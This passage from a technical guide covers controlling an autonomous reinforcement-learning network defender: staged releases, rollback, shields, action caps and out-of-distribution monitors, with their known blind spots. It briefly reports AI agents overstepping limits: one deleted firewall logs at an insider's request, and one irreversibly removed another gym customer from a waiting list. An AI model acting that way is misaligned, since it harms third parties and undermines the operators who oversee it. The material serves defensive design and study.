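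CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

CrowdStrike then corrected the number of inputs, made the program check that an input exists before reading it, and began testing every new file individually. It also began releasing data files in stages, first to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, with a waiting period at each stage. SecurityWeek reported that a company vice president described the new process to a US House subcommittee. By July 2025, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers could keep their machines on a particular version of the data files and set separate schedules for test systems, workstations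 and critical infrastructure.

Microsoft now requires security companies in one of its partner programmes to release updates gradually and monitor the effects (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025).

### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and website owners can block requests based on that score. The model depends on a file that lists the features, or traits of a request, that it uses. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network to keep up with attackers.

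On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query built a file that normally listed about 60 features, and the duplicates pushed it over the software's fixed limit of 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). The software that routes Cloudflare's traffic crashed, and most of the company's core traffic stopped flowing. The failure began at about 11:20 UTC, core traffic had largely recovered by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

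Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to find. Only the updated part of the database produced bad files, so every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one, and services recovered and then failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time, and engineers suspected an attack. Staging the database change did little good because the database's output still went to the whole network at once.

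To end the outage, engineers first stopped the system from generating new files. They then inserted an earlier file they knew was good and restarted the routing software. If they had inserted the good file first, the next automatic update could have replaced it within minutes.

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change that let its web firewall inspect larger requests, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular software framework. An internal testing tool couldn't handle requests that large. Engineers didn't need the tool, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off using a system that delivers changes to the entire network within seconds.

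Cloudflare (2025) reported in its post-mortem that its "killswitch" for quickly disabling misbehaving firewall rules triggered the outage. The switch had worked in several earlier incidents, and the engineers followed the standard procedure. But nobody had ever used it on the type of rule they were disabling, which runs a second set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the second set. Because of a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, the software then tried to read the results of the skipped rules, which did not exist, and returned errors to visitors.

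This outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. It lasted 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, until engineers reversed the change. Cloudflare's newer routing software, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of error, kept working.

After the November outage, Cloudflare listed more global killswitches among its planned improvements, which is still a reasonable plan. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary by a reliability specialist, strongly favours such switches but notes that every reliability feature adds complexity and can create new ways to fail. An operator who installs an off-switch for a learned policy should test it at every stage of a release, on each kind of action the policy can take, including while an isolation is in progress.

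In May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually, monitors the effects and rolls them back automatically. If a service receives a file it can't read, it should now keep using the last good one. Cloudflare predicts that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. The company says that "most" internal configuration changes now go out in stages.

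### What carries over to a learned policy

None of these failures involved a reinforcement learning policy. The November outage involved a machine-learning model, but the fault was in a file the model depended on, not in the model's decisions. The CrowdStrike file and the firewall switch had no connection to machine learning.

The best-supported lesson is that data needs the same staged release as software. Both companies released their programs gradually, but all three failures came from changes that bypassed the stages. An operator could easily repeat this mistake by releasing a new neural network in stages and then editing its alert mappings on every host in one afternoon. Changes that seem harmless need staging too. Cloudflare's engineers had good reason to think turning off an unused test tool was safe.

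A mismatch between a policy and its inputs could be harder to notice than CrowdStrike's, because it may not crash anything. Suppose an update inserts a new column at the start of the invented company's alert table. The policy now reads each host's alerts as the next host's, so it still produces valid commands but isolates the wrong machines. In November, Cloudflare's older routing software similarly kept running when it received the oversized file, but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many legitimate visitors.

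Automatic rollback can catch only some of a learned policy's failures. When Cloudflare's software fails, visitors get error pages, and in both outages automated checks detected the problem within about three minutes of the first errors. An operator could use the same approach for a policy that crashes, stops receiving data or isolates half the office's computers. But a wrong isolation looks the same as a correct one until somebody investigates, which may take hours. A learned policy therefore needs longer stages and people to review its actions. The invented company will also have far fewer events to learn from than Cloudflare, which can measure errors across a vast number of requests.

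Both companies had skipped the stages to deploy faster. Delay is a serious objection to staging in security, because an attacker can exploit every hour in which some hosts lack the latest protection. Cloudflare wrote after the outages that near-instant changes are useful but "rarely necessary". Even a short first stage would probably have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty file, because it crashed a machine the next time Windows sent the program a certain kind of routine notification.

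A new policy is usually less urgent than a new description of an attack because the previous policy is still defending the other hosts. The exception is a version that fixes a weakness attackers are already using, in which case the company could add a temporary fixed rule while the new policy goes through its stages.

The operator also has to be able to reach the rollback controls. Cloudflare uses its own security products internally, and during both outages its access controls kept some engineers from reaching the tools they needed. It has since created backup routes to 18 key services and practised using them in an exercise with more than 200 staff. A defender that can isolate hosts and suspend accounts could lock operators out directly. If the invented company's policy isolates the administrator's computer, nobody may be able to roll the policy back. The rollback controls should therefore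 sit on a machine and an account that the policy cannot restrict.

### Why withdrawing a bad version may not repair the damage

CrowdStrike's quick withdrawal of its faulty file helped only the machines that had not yet received it or could stay online long enough to download the replacement. Many machines crashed every time they started up. In its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), CrowdStrike told customers to try restarting, preferably with a network cable, because a wired connection comes up faster than wifi and gives the machine a better chance of downloading the new file before it crashes. If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand, and an encrypted machine might also require a recovery key. Customers could repair a cloud server by attaching its disk to another server, deleting the faulty file and moving the disk back, or by restoring a copy of the disk from before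 the update.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. Two days later, more than 97% of the usual number of Windows machines were online, and by 29 July about 99% were, which is within normal weekly variation. Falcon can now detect that a machine is crashing repeatedly and switch it to safe mode, so the repair no longer requires a person at the keyboard.

A Cloudflare outage on 20 February 2026 is closer to a failure that a learned defender might cause, because the faulty program was taking a series of actions by itself. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automated task that the company was introducing as part of its programme to make changes safer. The task was meant to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. A badly written request returned every customer's address blocks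 instead of only those awaiting removal, and the task began deleting them all.

An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 address blocks, a quarter of the total, and many customers' services had become unreachable. The other three quarters were not withdrawn because the task worked through the list gradually. Stopping the task did not restore the withdrawn blocks. Some customers reconnected their own addresses through Cloudflare's website, and engineers restored about 800 blocks at around 20:20 UTC. The remaining 300 took until 23:03 because the task had also deleted the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services.

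| Failure | Time until the company withdrew or stopped the cause | Time until recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | About 10 days for 99% of machines |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | About 3 hours 10 minutes | About 5 hours 45 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 20 February 2026 | 50 minutes | About 5 hours |

Only the firewall failure ended as soon as engineers reversed the change, because the faulty rule had produced errors one request at a time and made no lasting changes. But if a bad policy has isolated 12 of the invented company's machines, they will stay isolated after the rollback until somebody reverses each containment action. The company should therefore record the policy version with every containment action, so that it can immediately list what the bad version did.

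The previous policy may also perform poorly after a rollback because, with 12 machines isolated, the alerts could look unlike anything in its training. It might then isolate more machines. It would be safer to have it only observe and recommend actions until people have reviewed those 12 machines.

### Policies that keep learning

All of this is simpler if the company freezes the policy before releasing it. Version 7 then follows the same learned rule in June as in March, so all 300 reviewed actions are evidence about the same policy. A policy that keeps learning in service changes its parameters. If the invented company's policy updated itself every 50 minutes, it would go through more than 4,000 versions in the 150 days needed to collect 300 actions. Hardly any of those versions would have taken even one containment action, and the clean record would come from versions that were no longer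 running.

Rollback is harder when the policy keeps learning while in use, because there may be no obvious version to return to. If analysts discover a wrong containment on Friday, the cause could be something the policy learned on Thursday or a gradual drift that began three weeks ago. The company can save a copy of the policy every day, but it still has to work out which copies are sound. Returning to a very old copy would discard anything useful the policy has learned since, such as that the new payroll software produces harmless alerts every Monday.

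Restoring the old parameters may not be enough. Many RL programs store recent experience and train on it repeatedly. If an attacker has filled that store with misleading alerts, an earlier version that resumes training on the same data could learn the same mistake. The company would have to pause learning, remove the suspect data and restore the training program's other saved settings along with the policy. Cloudflare's engineers faced a much simpler version of this problem in November, when they had to stop automatic file updates from replacing the old file they wanted to restore.

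The policy's own actions also affect what it learns next. An isolated machine may produce few alerts whether or not it was ever compromised. If the reward is higher when there are fewer alerts, the policy can be rewarded for a wrong isolation and become more likely to repeat the mistake. Restoring an earlier policy doesn't correct the misleading rewards already recorded.

A more manageable arrangement is to have a frozen policy defend the network while a separate copy learns from recent data. When the copy seems better, the company freezes it, gives it a version number, tests it and restarts the staged release with the four IT machines. The defender then adapts over weeks instead of minutes, which is a disadvantage against an attacker who changes tactics quickly. But the company always knows which policy is in control and which one it can go back to.

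## Limiting which actions the policy can carry out

A staged release can't test rare actions well, so the operator also needs action limits, which are fixed rules outside the policy that block, delay or cap its actions. Most of the evidence on these limits comes from simulators and official guidance, plus one case where RL controlled real equipment outside security.

### Permissions

The simplest limit is a short list of allowed actions. If the invented company removes shutdown, its agent's 81 choices fall to 41 and the policy loses little, because isolation also stops an intruder from spreading. Tholl and colleagues gave their simulated defender six types of action, including isolating a host and reconnecting it. Reconnection needs its own check because, in their simulator, an intruder's session is still there when an isolated host is reconnected, unless the defender has removed it separately.

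A list inside the agent's own software is only as reliable as that software. The company can instead put a separate program, a gateway, between the agent and the network. The agent sends a request such as "isolate host 17", and the gateway checks it against the rules and, if they allow it, carries it out with its own credentials. The agent's account can only read alerts and submit requests.

Limiting the policy's actions follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from five countries, calls strict adherence to this principle critical. The guidance, which is mainly about language-model agents, also recommends temporary credentials for high-impact actions and a ban on agents changing their own permissions. In one of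 its examples, an agent can write to any file on a company's computers so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

A written instruction does not restrict which actions a language-model agent can carry out. Britain's NCSC advises operators to add technical controls rather than rely on prompts alone, according to the technology news site DIGIT. In a blog post reprinted by New Business, the NCSC also suggests limiting when an agent can act. The invented company might let its agent isolate office machines on its own only at night, when few people are using them and no analyst is on duty.

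Actions that are hard to reverse need extra checks. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a class, and could not reverse the change. The agencies' joint guidance recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The invented company's classification might look like this:

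| Action | How to reverse it | Check before the gateway acts |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office machine | One command | Caps on the number of isolations |
| Block a server's traffic to office machines | One command, but some work may fail meanwhile | Caps, plus alerts from two separate security products |
| Isolate a server | One command, but an interrupted payroll run may need repair | A person's approval |
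| Wipe and reinstall a machine | Restore a backup and lose anything newer | A person's approval and a fresh copy of the disk |

The same guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Isolating a spare laptop might qualify, but isolating the payroll server doesn't.

### Masks and shields

The operator can apply a rule before or after the policy chooses an action. A *mask* removes forbidden actions from the policy's options. A *shield* checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is forbidden. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses "shield" for both, calling the first preemptive and the second post-posed.

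Masking adjusts the scores that the neural network gives to actions, before a standard formula turns those scores into probabilities. It leaves the scores of permitted actions unchanged and adds a huge negative number to the score of each forbidden action, which makes that action's probability practically zero.

Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, tested masks in a simulator of a ship's control system. In the hardest setting, where a quarter of the defender's actions failed and each component had a 3% chance of a false alert per step, masking raised the average reward from −2.791 to −0.743. A set of fixed rules scored −1.895. The masked policy reached that reward in under a million training steps, while the unmasked policy was still worse after 2.5 million. But these masks removed invalid actions,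 such as sending a new command to a component that was still carrying out the last one, and Wilson and colleagues left safety-critical masks to future work.

Penalising forbidden actions in the reward is a poor substitute for masking them. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found, in a strategy game, that penalties worked badly when there were many invalid actions. It also found that policies trained with a mask still behaved usefully once it was removed. If a mask breaks, the policy may therefore still perform well enough that operators don't notice, so the gateway should also enforce the same rules.

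A shield works on a policy that is already trained and frozen, but someone has to choose what replaces a forbidden action. If the replacement is always to wait, a policy that tries to isolate the payroll server may repeat the request every 30 seconds, leaving the company with no defence in the meantime. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the policy rank several actions so that the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one. They also warn that a policy trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, and therefore needs the shield for as long as it runs.

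The shield's replacement action also has to take effect. In the simulator for the fourth CAGE challenge, every action takes time. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) found that if outside software orders an action while an agent is busy, the simulator drops the order without reporting an error and records only that the agent slept. An operator who counted orders would think the shield had intervened when it hadn't. The log should therefore include both the action the policy requested and the action that ran. Any later training should use the action that ran, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises.

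Because a shield is separate from the policy, the operator can change the shield's rules without retraining the policy. *Follow the STARs* (2025) contrasts this with methods that build the rules into training and have to retrain whenever the rules change. For example, an operator who installs a new database server can add a rule to protect it the same day.

### How to compute a shield

Some rules require looking ahead, because an action that is harmless now can make a violation unavoidable later. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Its valve lets in up to two litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. A shield must therefore prevent the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

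Their algorithm treats defence as a game between the defender and everything else, including the attacker:

1. Write down what must never happen. For the invented company, this might be having fewer than two of the four servers in service.
2. Build a simplified model of the network that lists everything that could happen after each action.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the sides take turns. Each position records the state of the network and whose turn it is. Mark every position that breaks the rule as lost.
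4. Work backwards. If it is the attacker's turn and at least one move leads to a lost position, mark the position as lost. If it is the defender's turn, mark it as lost only if every action leads to a lost position. Repeat until there is nothing left to mark.
5. In each remaining position, permit only the actions that lead to another remaining position.

If W is the set of remaining positions, the permitted actions in position v are

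Safe(v) = {a : next(v, a) is in W}

Suppose the attacker can take down one server per turn, and the defender can isolate a server, return one to service or wait. If two servers are in service on the attacker's turn, the attacker can take one down and break the rule that at least two must stay in service. So when three are in service on the defender's turn, the shield blocks the defender from isolating one, even though the remaining two would still satisfy the rule.

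If the network starts in W, no choice by the policy can lead to a violation. The defender always has at least one permitted action in W, since step 4 would otherwise have marked the position as lost. For the same reason, no attacker move leads out of W. This guarantee holds however the policy was trained, even if the policy is bad. The shield also interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if, according to the model, a violation could then become unavoidable.

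The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything that can happen. The example assumes that the defender can return a server to service in one turn. If that takes an hour, the attacker can take down the remaining servers first, and the guarantee no longer holds. If the model had included the slow repair, step 4 would have marked every position as lost, and the company would have learned in advance that no shield could enforce its rule.

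Alshiekh and colleagues promise safety only in networks that match the model, so their algorithm counts any event that the model ruled out as a win for the defender. After such an event, which shows that the model is wrong, the shield permits every action. An operator should change this so that the event raises an alarm and stops the policy.

### Shields for network defence

In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) applied the method to a simulated network of five hosts. Their rule required that the attacker never hold or disable the database and the backup server at the same time, and that at least three hosts stay in service. The game had 150,000 positions, of which 100,000 broke the rule outright. Working backwards from these, they marked another 26,270 as lost. The starting position was among the remaining 23,730, so a safe defence existed. On average, the shield allowed 72%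 of the defender's actions.

Hsain and Almuhammadi then trained an attacker and a defender against each other within those limits. The defender kept an average of 53.9% of the hosts clean. This figure rose to 77.9% when they lowered the minimum number of hosts in service from three to two, so the stricter limit had made the defender much less effective. But removing a forgotten VPN connection, which gave the attacker a shortcut, raised the figure to 80.7% with the minimum still at three. An operator who finds that a limit weakens the defense too much should look for such shortcuts before loosening it.

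A shield prevents only what its rule forbids. In a more heavily connected version of the network, the defender never broke the rule but kept only 22.7% of the hosts clean.

This small simulation makes the problem easier by assuming that both sides see the true state of every host, that actions always work, and that the sides take turns. A real agent has only alerts, so it may treat a compromised server as clean, and the shield will then look up the wrong position. Size is also an obstacle, because the invented company's 40 hosts, with five possible conditions each, have 5⁴⁰ combinations, or about 9 × 10²⁷. A practical shield would have to track much less, such as the number of servers in service.

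Other shields use probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that calculates the risk of each action and blocks those above a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. In its tests on simple grid worlds, a few violations still occurred at those thresholds. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns its model of the environment from data and updates as more arrives. That helps when nobody can write an accurate model, but the agent then has to try unfamiliar actions to find out which are dangerous, and few companies would want it to do this on their servers.

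Rules about the defender's own actions are much easier to enforce than rules about the results of those actions. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepMind, Google and Trane used RL to control the cooling equipment of two real facilities and cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the controller could guarantee limits on its own commands but could only predict whether future sensor readings would stay within bounds. Similarly, the invented company can guarantee that its agent will isolate no more than two hosts an hour, but not that the payroll server will not be compromised.

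### Caps on rate and reach

A *rate cap* limits how many hosts the agent can contain in a given time, and a *reach cap* limits how many it can keep contained at once. Suppose the invented company joins a group with 2,000 hosts, and the agent defends all of them, still taking one action every 30 seconds. Without a cap, a faulty policy could isolate 120 hosts an hour. A rate cap of 2% of hosts an hour would limit that to 40.

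At that rate, the agent could still contain 320 hosts over an eight-hour night if nobody notices, so the company also needs a reach cap, which limits how many hosts can be contained at once. With a cap of 100, the agent would have to stop during the third hour. On the original 40-host network, 2% is less than one host, so a small company should set its caps as whole numbers.

The details of counting matter:

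- The cap should cover any 60-minute period. If the count resets on the hour, the agent can isolate 80 hosts between 09:40 and 10:20.
- It should count affected hosts, since a single firewall command could cut off hundreds.
- An isolation that the network hasn't yet confirmed should count until it fails, or a slow network would let the agent exceed the cap.
- During a staged release, the old and new policies should share one cap.

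A cap that limits mistakes also limits the response to a fast attack. Suppose 30 of the 2,000 hosts are compromised when the agent starts to respond, and the number doubles every 15 minutes. The agent picks the right host every time. If x is the number of compromised hosts that the agent has not yet isolated, then

dx/dt = rx − c

where r is the attack's growth rate, about 2.77 per hour, and c is the number of isolations per hour. At full speed, c is 120, and the agent can win as long as x is below c/r, or about 43. It therefore clears the network in about 26 minutes, after 51 isolations.

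With the cap, the agent reaches its limit of 40 isolations after 20 minutes, when about 10 compromised hosts remain and 11 more isolations would end the attack. It then has to wait 40 minutes, during which the 10 hosts become about 62. The agent cannot catch up once there are more than 43, even at full speed. An intruder could also use up the quota before attacking by provoking false alarms.

The company could have the gateway alert an analyst after 30 isolations, but at full speed that leaves only five minutes to decide whether to raise the cap. It could also permit extra isolations in advance when the evidence is unusually strong, such as when a host contacts a decoy server that no employee has reason to use. Or it could raise the cap and accept more wrong containments. The right cap depends on two figures that don't come from the policy's training: how many machines the help desk can reconnect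 in an hour and how fast the company expects an attack to spread.

### Protected assets and safe places for attackers

A protected-asset list names the hosts and accounts that the agent must not contain without further checks. It would normally include the payroll server, the administrators' accounts and the machine that holds the rollback controls. The agent should not have permission to edit the list.

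Exempting a host from the agent's actions gives an attacker a safe place to work. In the Swedish trial, the Guided attacker went straight for the payroll server, so fully exempting that server would have kept the agent from defending the attacker's main target. Attackers can find exempt hosts without seeing the list by triggering a few alerts on different machines and watching which ones the agent leaves alone. Security products already in use offer similar exclusions.

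One option is to protect the host from only the most disruptive actions. The gateway could stop the agent from isolating the payroll server but let it block traffic between the server and office machines, leaving the server's connection to the bank open. An intruder on the server could then reach fewer machines, and employees would still get paid. The intruder could still steal data through the open connection, so the company needs to know which connections each critical server requires.

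Many exemptions begin with a temporary problem, such as a software installation that sets off alerts, and stay in place because nobody remembers to remove them. The company could give each exemption an owner and a time limit, perhaps a few hours for maintenance and 90 days for a server. It should warn the owner before the exemption expires, so that a payroll server, for example, doesn't lose protection it still needs.

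For the remaining cases, the agent can refer the decision to a person. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) calls for explicit thresholds for human intervention, and the agencies' guidance is that designers or operators should set them, not the agent. Referral is slow, so the gateway could apply the narrower block immediately while an analyst decides whether to isolate the server completely. The company has to decide in advance what happens if no analyst responds. For the payroll server, it might keep the narrow block on payday and isolate the server on any other night.

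## Detecting conditions the policy was not trained for

Action limits restrict the damage a bad decision can do, but they don't detect when the policy faces conditions it was not trained for. A neural network returns an action for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Operators can therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate program that compares current conditions with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ. Researchers call such conditions *out-of-distribution*, or OOD.

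An agent that defends a network is likely to meet conditions it was not trained for. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) lists three things that can change after training: the network's layout, the attackers' strategies and the attackers' capabilities.

The main cyber-defence evidence on these monitors comes from one simulated network. The evidence for newer methods comes from simulated games and robots, plus one trial on a physical robot. None of the studies below tested a monitor on a production network.

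### Observations, transitions and uncertainty

A monitor can test the current observation, the transition from one observation to the next, or the uncertainty of either the policy or a model trained on the same data. The formulas below follow *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for comparing detectors.

A standard test of the observation is the Mahalanobis distance:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

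Here x is the current observation, μ is the average observation in training, and Σ records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. For a single number, the formula reduces to ((x − μ)/σ)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the invented company's mail server normally produces four alerts per step with a standard deviation of two, a step with 14 alerts scores 25. If alerts on the mail server and the office machines usually rise together, a rise on the mail server alone scores higher than a rise on both.

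This test misses faults that leave each observation looking ordinary. If the alert feed runs five minutes late, every observation is genuine but old. If isolation commands stop working, the alerts may still look like those from attacks in training.

To test transitions, the operator trains a model to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. One widely used version, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), trains several neural networks, draws sample predictions from each and measures the error of the closest:

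z = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖²

where s′ is the observation that followed and ŝ is a prediction. If the model expects an isolated host to go quiet and the host keeps producing alerts, the score rises. But a transition test can miss an unfamiliar situation that develops predictably. During a company-wide holiday, for example, almost every machine may be off, which never happened in training, yet each quiet step follows naturally from the last.

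The third test measures how much several networks disagree. If M networks each predict the next observation and s̄ is their average prediction, the score is

z = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

An ensemble of networks trained on different samples of the same data should give similar outputs where the networks had plenty of examples and different outputs elsewhere. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to the network that estimates an agent's future reward. Ensembles tended to give more reliable uncertainty estimates than dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found that ensembles performed best of three uncertainty methods.

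The disagreement formula does not use the observed outcome. Suppose five networks predict 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 alerts after an isolation, and 12 arrive. Their disagreement is only 0.004, so an uncertainty monitor raises no alarm. The transition score is (12 − 3.1)², or about 79. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) warn in *RAPT*, a study of monitoring for humanoid robots, that uncertainty methods can miss changes in the environment when the policy remains confidently wrong. The probability a policy assigns to its chosen action has the same weakness. A policy may choose isolation with 99% probability because isolation earned a good reward in every similar training case.

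All three tests miss some mistakes. For example, the company's simulator might leave out the nightly backup, which produces the same alerts as an intruder. When the real backup runs, the observation is familiar, the neural networks' outputs agree, and the policy isolates the backup server. The alerts then stop, as the transition model predicted. The policy is wrong, but the data match its training, so the operator also has to monitor how the policy's actions affect users.

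### A monitor for a simulated network defender

An early test in cyber defence comes from Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*. They monitored transitions in the 13-computer network of the second CAGE challenge, where the defender had 145 possible actions. One scripted attacker, Meander, takes over each part of the network before moving to the next. The other, B_line, heads straight for the critical server. The method works as follows:

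1. Run the trained defender against one attacker for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps and record every state, action and next state. This produces a million transitions and took about 27 hours per attacker.
2. Record which states followed each combination of state and action, and how often. The paper uses a probabilistic neural network for this, but without the usual final decision layer it works much like a lookup table.
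3. While the defender is running, look up the previous state and action. Accept the new state if it followed them in training with a probability above a threshold, ρ.
4. Otherwise raise an alarm, which in their system makes the defender restore the affected machine.

A state is a string of 52 bits, four for each computer. That allows far too many combinations to list, but the defender reached only a small number of them.

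Samaddar and colleagues then ran 1,000 new episodes against each attacker, using the monitor trained on that attacker. They counted an episode as flagged if the monitor flagged at least one of its transitions. Nothing had changed since training, so an ideal monitor would have flagged no episodes.

| Threshold ρ | Episodes flagged, Meander | Episodes flagged, B_line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
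| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the threshold at zero, the monitor flags only transitions that never occurred in training. Raising the threshold lets the monitor also flag transitions that occurred rarely. One sighting in a million transitions is a frequency of 0.000001, so the table's first increase, from zero, is to about ten sightings. The paper doesn't test requiring two or three sightings, which would fall between those settings.

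The monitor also needs an exact match across all 13 computers, so a small difference on one of them creates a different state. Normal operation can therefore include many transitions that are individually rare, and a single one is enough to flag an episode. If 1.5% of steps are rare and they occur independently, the share of 100-step episodes with at least one is

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

which matches the B_line result.

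This explanation treats ρ as a share of all the training data, as the paper defines it, but elsewhere the paper describes the probability as conditional on the previous state and action. If it is conditional, a recorded transition could fall below 0.00001 only if its state and action had occurred together more than 100,000 times, so it is hard to see how every episode could contain one. Even if ρ is a share of all the data, the jump is surprisingly steep. Only about one step in 7,000 against Meander was completely new, which suggests that transitions seen fewer than ten times would be fairly uncommon too. The paper doesn't give the counts that would settle this. An operator who copies the method should plot the alarm rate at one, two, three and more sightings before choosing a threshold.

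Another weakness of the zero threshold is that it depends on how much data the operator has collected. In *Neurosymbolic Autonomous Agents for Cyber-Defense*, a set of project slides (Koutsoukos, 2025), a monitor trained on 1,000 episodes flagged 128 of 1,000 Meander episodes, while one trained on 10,000 flagged 15. The invented company would need almost a year to record a million transitions on its own network, and the network would change in the meantime.

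Training the monitor in a simulator avoids the wait but reintroduces the differences between simulator and network. Koutsoukos's team also ran the defender for one 50-step episode on an emulated network with a monitor trained in simulation. When the defender analysed a user's machine, a routine action, it produced a transition that never appeared in the simulator's data.

### How many false alarms this would mean

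The zero-threshold result gives a rough alarm rate. Against Meander, the monitor flagged 15 episodes in 100,000 steps:

15 / (1,000 × 100) = 0.00015 per step

The invented company's agent takes 2,880 steps a day, so this would mean about three false alarms a week. The B_line figure would mean about one a month. At a threshold of 0.00001, the Meander monitor would raise at least one alarm every 50 minutes.

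These numbers are extrapolated from a simulator and could be far off on a real network. They are minimums even for the simulator, because an episode with five alarms counts the same as an episode with one. As in the Swedish trial, every episode contained an attack, so the test provides little evidence about the alarm rate on days without an attack.

### Detecting a new attacker

A low alarm rate is useful only if the monitor also catches real changes. Samaddar and colleagues tested this by having the attacker switch from Meander to B_line at a random step, and they report that the monitor flagged the switch on the next step. When they removed the policy and monitor for B_line, so that B_line became an unknown attacker, the number of flagged transitions per episode rose sharply. This was a fairly easy test because the two attackers behave very differently. They also don't report how many switches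 the monitor missed.

A smaller change in strategy would be harder to detect. *CyberWorld* (2026) proves a limit on how much a new strategy can alter the transitions that the defender sees:

TV(T, T′) ≤ TV(π, π′)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. T and T′ are the distributions of the next state under the old and new strategies, and π and π′ are the distributions of the attacker's next action. The proof assumes that the network responds to a given attack action in the same way under both strategies.

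If the distance between the two strategies is 0.05, a test of a single transition can detect the new strategy at a rate no more than five percentage points above its false-alarm rate on the old one. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, it detects the change at most 5.1% of the time. Combining evidence from many steps makes detection more likely but gives the attacker more time.

An analyst can't tell what the attacker has done even from a correct alarm. In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) extended the defender to predict the attacker's last action from two successive observations and the defender's own action. They used the same simulator, and their method, like FOE-Dreamer, needed a record of the attacker's true actions during training.

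### Newer detectors from outside security

Later detectors use numerical scores instead of exact matches, so they can treat 11 alerts as similar to 12. Researchers usually compare these detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the design very simple. For each number in the observation, DEEDEE takes the last ten values and calculates two features. One is their average. The other measures how close the latest value is to the earlier ones:

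k = s × exp(−Σ(x_latest − xᵢ)² / w²)

where s and w are constants that the operator tunes. The result is close to s if the value has been steady and close to zero if it has just jumped. An isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees that gives high scores to unusual points, scores the two features. DEEDEE then averages the scores across all the numbers in the observation.

Aljaafari and colleagues compared DEEDEE with DEXTER, an earlier detector that calculates 794 features for each number. In 24 tests with noise that persisted from one step to the next, DEEDEE matched or beat DEXTER in 17, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.96. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, while DEXTER took 20 minutes. The tests used a simulated balancing pole and a simulated robot arm.

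DEEDEE uses only observations, which is a disadvantage when the fault is in the actions. When severe random errors affected the robot arm's actions, DEEDEE scored 0.65, while PEDM, which predicts the effect of each action, scored 0.99. Averaging scores across hosts on a network could also be a problem, because 39 ordinary hosts would dilute the score of a single abnormal one. Munn and colleagues improved their detection measure by 14.3% by using the largest score among a robot's sensors instead of the average.

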